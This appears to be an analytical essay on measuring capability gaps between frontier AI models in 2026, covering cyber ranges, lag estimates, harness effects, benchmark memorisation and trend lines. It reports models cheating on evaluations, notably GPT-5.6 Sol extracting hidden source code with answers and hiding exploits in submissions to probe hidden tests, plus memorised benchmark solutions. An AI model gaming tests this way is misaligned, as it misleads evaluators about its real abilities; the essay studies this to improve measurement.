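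A mistake in the network made the task easier than AISI intended. The models could disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and no security staff were watching. These conditions make the successes less impressive, but if they were the same for all three models, they don't explain why one always failed and two always succeeded.

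Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* infers from the results that the Astra models are far better than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. They may be, but the reported results on Zero Energy are all for OpenAI models. Mythos Preview's results come from an older range, "The Last Ones", and no common scale connects the two ranges. To measure the difference, AISI would have to run Mythos Preview on Zero Energy or report the Astra models' results on "The Last Ones".

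Zero Energy is more useful for the question AISI left open in May. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI raised its forecasts of cyber progress repeatedly during 2026, and that models still progressed faster than it expected. This counts against April's results being an outlier after which models returned to the earlier trend. It doesn't show whether progress sped up, because passing a new cyber range doesn't give a doubling time.

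Cheating is another reason for caution about all of these tests. In July, AISI reported finding it in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. Undetected cheating can make a model appear to have a skill it lacks, so comparisons are safest when the testers have read the transcripts of the successful attempts.

### Lags between developers

Government testers also estimate how many months one developer is behind another. AISI finds an older leading model that scored about the same as the developer's model and counts the months between the two releases. The estimate depends mainly on the tests and the release dates, and it doesn't require a trend line or an assumption about how much capability a point represents.

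In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applied the method to two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Both are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. AISI estimated they were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber skills. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025.

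The spread of four to seven months comes mainly from differences between tests. On AISI's separate hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", it only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Because AISI has many separate tasks but few ranges, it gives the range result less weight.

CAISI uses a statistical model instead of matching scores by eye. Like Epoch AI, it bases the model on item response theory, but it works with individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks:

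probability of success = σ(capability of the model − difficulty of the task)

CAISI's model has no slope term, so CAISI assumes that extra capability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. It reports capability on a scale where 400 points multiply those odds by ten. In May it scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260, Opus 4.6 at 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The 261-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 means that GPT-5.5 should solve about 82% of the tasks that Opus 4.6 has an even chance of solving.

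In the May evaluation, CAISI gave equal weight to each of five fields, including cybersecurity, software and mathematics, so a field can't dominate the result by having more benchmarks, as one could in Anthropic's index. Giving the fields equal weight is still a judgment call.

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the choice of tests can change an estimated lag:

| Tests | Closest earlier model | Estimated lag |
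|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| AISI's separate hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's "The Last Ones" | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's tests in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

DeepSeek's lag was by far the smallest on its own benchmarks. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not have picked tests because DeepSeek did badly on them. Some of CAISI's tests were also private, which makes it harder for a developer to train for them, even unintentionally.

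This comparison is relevant to Mythos Preview because Anthropic chose the benchmarks behind its own index. If a developer's selection of benchmarks can change a lag by six months, it could also account for much of a disputed five-month lead. The comparison doesn't show that Anthropic's selection exaggerated the jump.

The lag also varies between skills. In its July report, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a model six months older, but similar in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other skills from its cyber results. It also warned that the shorter lag did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because they had so far matched only models from before April.

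A first test of that second warning was Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July, about three months after the Mythos announcement. On average, it got slightly further on "The Last Ones" than Opus 4.6 but not as far as the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which is consistent with a lag of about five months.

Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing complete exploits. It captured 32% of the available points on ExploitBench but did not gain full control of the target on any of the 41 vulnerabilities. The most capable US models did so on an average of 20. Counting only complete exploits exaggerates this difference because it leaves out Kimi K3's partial progress. But full control is also what an attacker wants, and Mythos Preview's lead was clearest in that skill.

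In December, the deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cited a lag of four to six months for open-weight models and predicted that they would probably match the Astra models during 2027. The prediction assumes that developers can copy a jump as quickly as they copied earlier, slower progress. If they can, an open-weight model should have matched Mythos Preview between August and October 2026, but Kimi K3 came out too early to test this.

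## How test conditions widen or close a gap

The measured capability gap between two models can change by many months even when the models stay the same. Testers decide which successes count, what software a model works through, how much it may spend and which problems are in the test. Any of these decisions can change which model looks better.

### Scoring attempts that break the rules

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and calculated three very different time horizons from the same attempts. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its ReAct harness, a simple loop in which a model reasons, acts and sees the result. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it hid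 exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon in hours | 95% interval | Compared with the early Mythos Preview (17.4 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 | 5–40 | 2.5 months behind |
| Discard the attempt | 71 | 13–11,400 | 8 months ahead |
| Count it as success | over 270 | – | about 16 months ahead or more |

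The last column assumes that horizons double every four months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. Under either of the other rules, GPT-5.6 Sol is far ahead of both.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task. It succeeds three times, fails three times and cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon moved so much because METR has few long tasks, so changing the results on those tasks can shift the whole fitted curve.

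Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes a task in the intended way. This is a reasonable guide to the model's usefulness to someone who needs honest work, but it can understate ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task legitimately.

Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated assumes that it would otherwise have succeeded in them as often as it did in the rest. This is doubtful if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

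If cheating counts as success, the success rate measures how often the model passes by any means. Finding a hidden answer takes skill, but the time a person needs for the task no longer reflects the difficulty of what the model did. If a person needs 20 hours to write a program and the model copies it from a hidden file, the success is poor evidence of a 20-hour horizon.

METR did not consider any of the three values robust. The lowest depends on how much cheating the reviewers caught, the middle one is based on very little data, and the highest is far above 16 hours, the limit up to which METR trusts its suite. METR judged from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also thought the harness prompts and task wording could affect how often a model cheats, so a clearer instruction might change the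 horizon even if the model stayed the same.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR updated its time horizons in November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. More long tasks should make a horizon depend less on a few results. But METR's account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Adding tasks also doesn't settle how to score an attempt that breaks the rules.

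### What the harness lets a model remember

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games. A model gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with first-time human players. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs the benchmark and keeps some of the games semi-private so developers can't train on them.

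In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which gives every company's models the same basic interface and leaves each model to decide which notes to keep. The same model scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own memory management features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations into summaries.

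The two headline results also use different levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts. The 62.7% is from the maximum level and the 99.9% from a lower one called "high". At "high", Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The harness mattered more than the effort setting. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness.

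In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI had already investigated why memory matters so much. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes about them, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

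| Model | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and summaries | Harness with coding tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (13.3% on public games) | 38.3% (public games) | 95.35% (public games) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – | 99.95% (25 games) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | – |

On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, a lead of about 33 points for Astra. This is the fair comparison because both models used the same harness. Using Astra's 99.9% instead would raise the lead to about 70 points, but Astra achieved that result with a better memory, which Opus 5 did not have.

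Even the fair comparison doesn't quite measure the capability gap between the two companies' best models. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted that Anthropic's stronger model, Claude Fable 5, had no published result on the benchmark when Astra came out.

The gap can nearly close when models have coding tools. In Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Opus 5 completed every level when it had a searchable log of the game and could write and run programs. This doesn't show that Opus 5 equals Astra, because both models score near 100%, too close to the maximum for the test to reveal a difference. Strands Agents also makes the harness and reported the result itself, and its 25 games appear to be the public ones.

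The harness also does not explain Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%, which TNW itself had published, because the two scores come from different harnesses. But Astra still scored eight times as high when both models used the Standard harness. When both retained their reasoning, the gap was about 60 points. It would probably be larger on equal terms, because GPT-5.6 Sol's only result with retained reasoning is on the public games, where it had done better before.

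Sources disagree about whether the Provider Adapter is an unfair advantage. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes it as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW says it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both may be partly right, because anyone can use the features, but the features manage the memory of OpenAI's models. A fair alternative to the Standard harness would let each company's model use its own memory features. ARC Prize now plans to report both kinds of result, clearly labelled.

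### Equal tokens and equal spending

Models with the same token budget can cost very different amounts to run. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that GPT-5.5 cost a fifth to a quarter as much per token as Mythos Preview. At the same token budget, the two models completed almost the same number of steps on average in AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones". After plotting the results against estimated cost, the essay concludes that GPT-5.5 might substantially outperform Mythos Preview for the same money.

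That comparison used the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The later checkpoint finished the attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5, so it looks better at equal tokens. But if both models use about the same number of tokens per attempt, one attempt with Mythos Preview costs as much as four or five with GPT-5.5. At a 30% success rate, GPT-5.5 has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts (1 − 0.7⁴) and an 83% chance in five, compared with 60% for Mythos Preview in one attempt.

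Each successful attack would therefore cost two to two and a half times as much with Mythos Preview, even though the model succeeds twice as often per attempt. Each success rate comes from only ten attempts, so this comparison is more an illustration than an estimate. It also assumes that the attacker can keep trying. An attacker with only one chance before the defenders notice would prefer Mythos Preview because it is more likely to succeed on the first attempt.

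Extra attempts help little when a model has almost no chance of success. GPT-5.5 never completed AISI's "Cooling Tower", for example, but Mythos Preview did. If GPT-5.5's true success rate there is near zero, a fivefold price advantage won't close the gap. Giving both models the same budget mostly helps the cheaper one on tasks it can already do some of the time.

Price per token can also be a poor guide to the cost of a task, because some models need fewer tokens than others. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was only slightly more accurate than Opus 4.6 on the web-search test BrowseComp, but it used 226,000 tokens per task, compared with 1.11 million for Opus 4.6. A buyer could pay nearly five times as much per token for Mythos Preview and spend no more on each task.

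TNW reports that GPT-6 Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 75% more per task at maximum effort in tests by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. This implies that Astra used roughly 30% fewer tokens per task than Sol.

Whether there is a gap can depend on the effort setting. In November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum setting, but that the leading models were tied one setting lower. In most of the charts OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 Astra, the two companies' highest scores were similar, but OpenAI's models reached any given score at a much lower cost. As Mowshowitz warned, OpenAI chose which benchmarks to show, so the savings may be smaller on other tests.

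None of these comparisons strictly measures efficiency, because a price reflects what a company decides to charge as well as the computing power a model needs. A price cut alone would change the result at equal spending. Equal spending is the right comparison for a customer or an attacker with a limited budget. Price matters much less when the question is whether a model can do something that no earlier model could.

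### Memorised answers and faulty tests

Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, above the roughly 83.6% that a model should fairly be able to reach. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company found the benchmark's faulty problems. It chose 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one.

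The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the problems OpenAI reviewed, was a test that required details missing from the instructions. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the instructions. A programmer could fix the bug correctly and still fail because the function had another name. In a further 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for features that the instructions did not mention.

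By OpenAI's count, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty. Mythos Preview failed an average of about 30 problems per run, so even if all of those were faulty, it must have passed more than 50 of the 82. With CAISI's lower score for the model, 89.6%, it would still have passed at least 30 of them.

A model could pass some of these problems without having memorised the solution, because the faults make a problem extremely hard but not always impossible. It may guess the right name or know how later versions of the software worked. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them showed that it remembered the release notes for a later version of the program. Using remembered release notes is a less direct form of cheating than copying a solution, but the test was not meant to reward that knowledge either.

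There is stronger evidence that models had seen the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, including Claude Opus 4.5, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details from the original problem or solution for at least some tasks. Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change to a program and quoted a comment from it word for word. An earlier paper, *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, found that leading models given only a description of the fault could name the file that needed changing up to 76% of the time.

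Anthropic acknowledged signs of memorisation in Mythos Preview's answers but argued that it was "not a primary explanation" for the improvement. It used a Claude model to compare each answer with the official solution and estimate the probability that the tested model had memorised it. It also checked for comments copied from the solution. Anthropic removed every problem on which either check had flagged any of the models, then compared scores on the rest.

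At its reference setting, the filter removed 8–15% of the problems in each of three SWE-bench tests. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6, originally 13.1 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, shrank by no more than 3.5 points. The lead remained substantial at stricter and looser settings. Anthropic also pointed to similar gains on internal tests that are not in any training data.

*How good is Mythos?* cites an objection from a blog post by K. Matthew Dupree that an unreliable memorisation detector can leave a false lead in place. Suppose an old model solves 80 of 100 problems, and a new model solves the same 80 plus 14 that it has memorised. If the detector catches half of the memorised answers, Anthropic's method removes those seven problems from the test. The new model then scores 87 out of 93 and the old one 80 out of 93, which leaves a lead of 7.5 percentage points that is entirely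 due to memorisation.

Dupree's objection is correct, but the same example shows its limits. For the lead to shrink by only 3.5 points, the detector would have to miss about three quarters of the memorised answers. Missing that many would be poor performance, especially at a setting Anthropic chose to catch as many as possible. This is possible, though, because a model can rewrite a remembered solution so that it no longer resembles the original.

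The detector may also be unreliable. *How good is Mythos?* reports median estimated probabilities of memorisation, read from Anthropic's chart, of 42% for SWE-bench Pro and 35% for SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro's designers chose its problems to make memorisation less likely, and OpenAI had found less memorisation in it than in SWE-bench Verified. Either Mythos Preview had memorised an unexpected amount of SWE-bench Pro, or the estimates are unreliable. If it had memorised that much, the benchmark on which its lead in general ability most depends would be weaker evidence for that lead.

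Anthropic used a more convincing method on CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts. Most of its questions and answers were in the training data, so Anthropic altered 100 questions so that the correct answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. Mythos Preview did better on the altered questions than on the originals, which suggests that it wasn't relying on memory. The equivalent for SWE-bench would be to change the programs so that the old solutions no longer work. *How good is Mythos?* proposes a simpler test, asking the model for the solution without showing it the code.

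Memorisation widens a gap only if one model benefits from it more than the other. All the models that OpenAI examined had seen some of SWE-bench Verified, so part of the effect should cancel out. Mythos Preview also had a large lead over Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private PortBench, where memorised answers should not help. Mythos Preview therefore probably did improve at programming, but SWE-bench Verified is a poor measure of how much.

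SWE-bench Pro may not stay useful much longer either. The best score on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited it for similar faults.

### When better conditions reveal a better model

Testing models under equal conditions can also hide a real difference between them. If a new model is better at using tools, keeping notes or working for a long time, a test that limits those things removes the advantage it was supposed to measure. AISI's token cap may have had this effect on recent models.

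OpenAI makes a version of this argument about ARC-AGI-3. It says its models learn in training to keep their private reasoning and do so in its products, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests them in a condition that customers rarely encounter. ARC Prize accepts that testing models with their reasoning kept is legitimate, but still uses the Standard harness because it allows comparisons between companies. It also expects a truly general AI to be able to solve the games without special support.

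One way to separate the effects of a model and its harness is to give an older model the same help. If the older model improves just as much, the harness accounts for most of the gain. By this standard, Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol comes largely from the model, because retained reasoning helped both and a large difference remained. But coding tools can remove most of that difference. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reported a score of 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

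Zeng and colleagues designed a harness that directs the model to write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. They also reran low-scoring games at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. Astra developed a compact notation for rules and plans by itself, using only the notes that the Standard harness allowed. The newer model may thus have an ability that engineers had to build into the software for an older model, which is a real gain even if both systems end up with similar scores.

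Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called Astra "a meaningful step change" in OpenAI's launch announcement. The ARC-AGI-3 results support this for unfamiliar games, but those games have fixed rules and clear goals. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a task without an automatic check, and its staff judged none of the results useful. A large gain on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore not extend to research that depends on judgment.

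Before the main test, METR tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes problems that cause spurious failures. Afterward, it checks whether the model had enough tokens. These steps give each model a reasonable chance to show its ability, but a model with a well-tuned harness may look better than one whose quirks METR hasn't yet discovered.

The risk is greater when companies choose the conditions themselves. TNW reports that OpenAI changed five results in its Astra announcement after publication. The score it gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78%, then settled at 83%. Not all the changes favoured Astra, and OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points between runs and set-ups. But a reader who saw the 78% score would have seen a gap nearly ten points larger than the one first published.

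Terminal-Bench 2.0 provides the clearest sign that ordinary test conditions hid a gain by Mythos Preview. Its time limits penalise models that think for a long time or run on slow servers. Anthropic repeated the test after correcting some faulty tasks and raising the time limit to four hours, about four times the original. Mythos Preview's score rose from 82% to 92.1%, while GPT-5.4's rose from 68.3% to 75.3%. Mythos Preview's failures fell by more than half and GPT-5.4's by about a fifth, so the gap grew. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and changed the tasks and the time limit together, so it is impossible to tell how much of the extra lead came from the extra time. The comparison also left out GPT-5.5, which had roughly tied with Mythos Preview on the original version.

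## Whether the lead lasted

Fairer test conditions can show which of two existing models is better, but we need results from later models to tell whether one of them started a new trend. The rival accounts of Mythos Preview imply different results for later models, so the models released between April and December 2026 provide a partial test.

If the slope changed, later Anthropic models should move steadily further above the old line, which rises 13.6 points a year. If the level shifted, the distance should stay the same, and if the result was an outlier, the distance should disappear. Anthropic may also have made a one-off increase in training compute, which Todd described as bringing future capabilities into the present. In that case, progress should slow until the old line catches up.

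If Anthropic was catching up, the line through the best models of all laboratories should never bend, whatever happens to Anthropic's own line. If the gain was narrow, other models should soon match Mythos Preview in general ability but stay behind it in a few skills, such as writing exploits. Several of these predictions can come true together. For example, when a laboratory that was behind catches up, its own chart shows a level shift but the industry's chart shows no bend.

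### The Opus models

The first result came nine days after the Mythos announcement. Anthropic put Opus 4.7 about 1 point above the trend line of its earlier models, within the normal scatter, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. This looks like a return to trend, but it is weak evidence about Anthropic's pace of progress.

Nine days is too short to show a change in slope. If Anthropic's pace had doubled on 7 April, Opus 4.7 would have gained only a third of a point from it. Opus 4.7 is also probably in a smaller size class than Mythos Preview, and it set no record. The trend line runs through Anthropic's best models, so a weaker model released later can't show where the next record will fall.

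The result counts against the explanation that a new training method improved models of every size, because such a method should have lifted Opus 4.7 too, unless it came too late for Anthropic to use. Opus 4.8, released in late May, also stayed close to the old pace. On a reduced set of 11 benchmarks, Anthropic scored it at 155.5, 1.4 points above Opus 4.7. The old pace predicts a gain of 1.6 points over the six weeks between the two releases.

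In July, Anthropic scored Opus 5 at 162.1, nominally the company's highest result so far, and described it as the first Opus-class model above the old trend. An Opus model had therefore reached the higher level three and a half months after Mythos Preview, so Opus 4.7's result did not show that the jump was over.

### Anthropic's later records

Mythos 5, which came out on 9 June, is a better test because it advanced Anthropic's frontier. When Anthropic refitted its index that month, Mythos Preview scored 158.91 and Mythos 5 scored 161.29. The table shows what each account predicts for Mythos 5, starting from Mythos Preview's refitted score.

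| Account | Predicted score for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview was an outlier: back to the old line | 155.5 |
| Level shift: old pace of 13.6 points a year | 161.3 |
| Slope change: twice the old pace | 163.6 |
| Slope change: the steepest slope Anthropic fitted in April (67.4 points a year) | 170.5 |
| **Measured** | **161.3 (95% interval 157.3–165.4)** |

The measured score almost exactly matches the prediction for a level shift. The interval excludes the scores predicted by the outlier account and the steepest slope, but it includes the score predicted by a doubled pace, so the June result alone couldn't rule out a lasting doubling.

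By September the predictions of the two accounts had diverged further. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and scored it at 161.98 in that month's edition of the index, compared with 159.46 for Mythos 5. That gain of 2.5 points, added to the earlier 2.4, makes 4.9 points in the 147 days since the Mythos announcement. At the old pace, the gain would have been 5.5 points, and at double that pace it would have been 11.

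This is fairly good evidence for a level shift. Twice in a row, the gain was slightly below the old pace or very close to it, and less than half of what a doubling required. The evidence is still imprecise, because the interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0.

The result also counts against the idea that Anthropic had only brought forward progress it would otherwise have made later. Mythos Preview's lead over the old line was 5.8 points in April, and on these figures Anthropic's best model still led by about 5.2 in September, so any shrinkage was very slow. Mythos 5 also kept the higher level at less than half of Mythos Preview's price. Anthropic told customers to expect it to be "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" the earlier model in most cases. Todd had treated Mythos Preview's high price as a sign of its size, so either Anthropic soon needed less computing power for the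 same ability, or the price had been a poor guide to size.

Scores from different editions are not directly comparable, because Anthropic refits every score whenever it adds models and benchmarks. Refitting lowered Mythos 5's score from 161.29 in June to 159.46 in September, although the model had not changed. In the September edition, Mythos 5.1 is 1.25 points ahead of Opus 5, which scores 160.73. Comparing Mythos 5.1's September score with Opus 5's July score of 162.1 would wrongly suggest that Anthropic had made no progress.

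Anthropic reached the same conclusion in September, calling the Mythos Preview jump a one-time event that had shifted the entire trend line upward. In July it had said the picture was "not conclusive".

The jump could explain much of METR's apparently contradictory November finding, that Anthropic had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, without any lasting change of pace. A jump in the middle of a period makes a line fitted to that period steeper. Suppose Anthropic kept to 13.6 points a year for twelve months and gained an extra 5.8 points halfway through. Its average pace would be 1.4 times the old one, and a straight line through evenly spaced models would be about 1.6 times as steep. The jump would explain all of METR's ratio only if the earlier growth in METR's comparison was slower than 13.6 points a year.

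### Was AI speeding up the work?

Anthropic also looked for acceleration in its own research. In all three system cards from June to September, it found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. In June, it described AI assistance as "well short" of causing such a doubling, but in July only as "short" of it. By September, Anthropic was less confident than in earlier reports and mentioned early signs of a possible acceleration.

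Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic keeps many of the measures secret. Anthropic also acknowledged that the measures lag, so it would struggle to detect a very recent acceleration. Even if the pace is steady, AI could be contributing a great deal if progress would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic considered its staff's use of recent models a key factor in maintaining the current rate.

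METR's test results for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic quotes in the system card, fit with a limited contribution. The model did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 at speeding up the training of a small language model on a fixed budget. METR considered this consistent with an above-trend gain in some research skills, though Anthropic might have trained the model on similar tasks. The model was still below expert level at open-ended research and conceptual argument, which need more judgment. METR also suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated their productivity gain from Mythos Preview, which they put at fourfold.

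### Exploit writing after Mythos Preview

If the gain was narrow, Mythos Preview's lead should have lasted longer in exploit writing than in general ability. The May results for Opus 4.8 seem to show that it did.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, 11 benchmarks | 154.1 | 155.5 | 158.3 |
| ExploitBench, average points out of 16 | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 |
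| Firefox 147, full working exploits | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

Opus 4.8 closed a third of the gap to Mythos Preview on the general index but only about a ninth of the gap on the Firefox test. The raw percentages understate the Firefox gain, because success rates near zero rise slowly even when ability improves. On the log-odds scale that item response theory uses, going from 1.2% to 8.8% covers 39% of the distance to 70.8%. The same conversion gives 33% for ExploitBench. Opus 4.8 was therefore catching up at about the same rate in exploit writing as in general ability, so these results don't show whether the gain was narrow or broad.

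Opus 5 provides stronger evidence. It matched Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index and had become better at finding vulnerabilities, but Anthropic judged it substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. The difference persisted in September, when Mythos 5.1 was only about a month of progress ahead of Opus 5 on the index but substantially outperformed it on ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the Firefox test and Anthropic's test on open-source programs.

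Two models with nearly equal general scores can thus differ greatly in exploit writing. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, so the difference may reflect what each model was trained on. This supports the view that part of Mythos Preview's gain was specific to exploit writing. But these comparisons are all between Claude models, so they don't show how long Anthropic stayed ahead of other companies in that skill.

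### How often the record changes hands

A lead in general ability rarely lasts long. On the public ECI, Epoch AI lists 17 models that set a new record between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The median record stood for 48 days. OpenAI's o1 held the record longest, for 104 days, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost it after 16.

New records were frequent, but many replaced a record held by the same company. The record passed from one company to another only nine times, and OpenAI held it for about 94% of the time between September 2024 and June 2026.

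Mythos Preview is missing from the public list. *How good is Mythos?* estimated its score at 160.35 to 161.5 points, which would have taken the record from GPT-5.4 Pro (158.55) on 7 April. GPT-5.5 Pro would then have passed it 16 days later with 161.71. This doesn't prove that OpenAI regained the lead, because the estimates come from an earlier edition and the difference is well within the margin of error. The order also depends on which OpenAI model we use, since the standard GPT-5.5 scores 158.67, about two to three points below the estimates for Mythos Preview.

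Anthropic took the public record in June with Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for general release. It scored 162.48 and was still first when Epoch AI collected its data on 1 September, 84 days later. That was a long time to stay first by the standards of the list, and the frontier hardly moved during it.

### Did the industry's line bend?

Todd had proposed checking whether the next one or two major releases were also above trend on the public index. They were, but only slightly. GPT-5.5 Pro was about 1.4 months above Epoch AI's fitted line, and Fable 5 was about two weeks above.

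Epoch AI's line is a somewhat unfair standard for these two models, because they are among the 13 used to fit it and pull its upper end towards their own scores. A line fitted to only the 11 reasoning models that set records before Mythos Preview rises about 13.4 points a year, slightly less than Epoch AI's 14. The table compares both lines with the later records, including GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI scored at 167 after its release on 3 September.

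| Model | Public ECI | Months above Epoch AI's line | Months above the line through earlier records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April) | 161.71 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | 162.48 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 167 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

All three are above the line through the earlier records, and two are further above it than any of the 11 models used to draw it, so the industry may have had a small jump of its own in the spring. If the slope had changed, the lead would have grown steadily afterwards, and it didn't. But the earlier line predicts 164.3 points for 3 September if the pace stayed the same and 169.8 if it doubled on 7 April. Astra's score of 167 is almost exactly halfway between them, so it is not decisive.

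The answer also depends on the date. New records arrive in steps, so a frontier can spend months below a straight line and then jump above it without any change in its long-run pace. On 1 September, Fable 5 still had the best score on the list but was more than two months behind Epoch AI's line, and it would have been reasonable to conclude that progress had slowed. Two days later, Astra was a month and a half ahead of the line.

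A single model would have to be very unusual to prove a bend in the trend. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a record-setting model released on 3 September is 162.0 to 170.8. To score above it, Astra would have needed to be nearly five months ahead of the trend line. The test did not contradict the catching-up account's prediction of no bend, but it could easily miss a moderate one.

### Choosing a starting point

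People often project from one earlier model instead of using the fitted line. The result then depends on whether that model was above or below trend. At 14 points a year, the size of Astra's lead depends heavily on which model they start from.

| Starting model | Starting score | Expected score on 3 September | Astra's lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | 165.0 | 1.7 |
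| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 155.6 | 163.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 161.3 | 166.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 162.5 | 165.8 | 1.0 |

Starting from Opus 4.6 gives the largest lead because it was already behind the best models when it came out, so Anthropic's old deficit is counted as part of OpenAI's later gain. Starting from GPT-5.5 Pro gives the smallest lead because it was ahead of trend. An advocate could honestly report any lead from two weeks to nearly three months by choosing the starting model.

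Refitting the index also adds uncertainty. The table uses 155.6 for Opus 4.6 and 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro, but Epoch AI's September data give 154.98 and 161.71. With the September scores, Astra's lead becomes 3.4 months measured from Opus 4.6 and less than a week measured from GPT-5.5 Pro.

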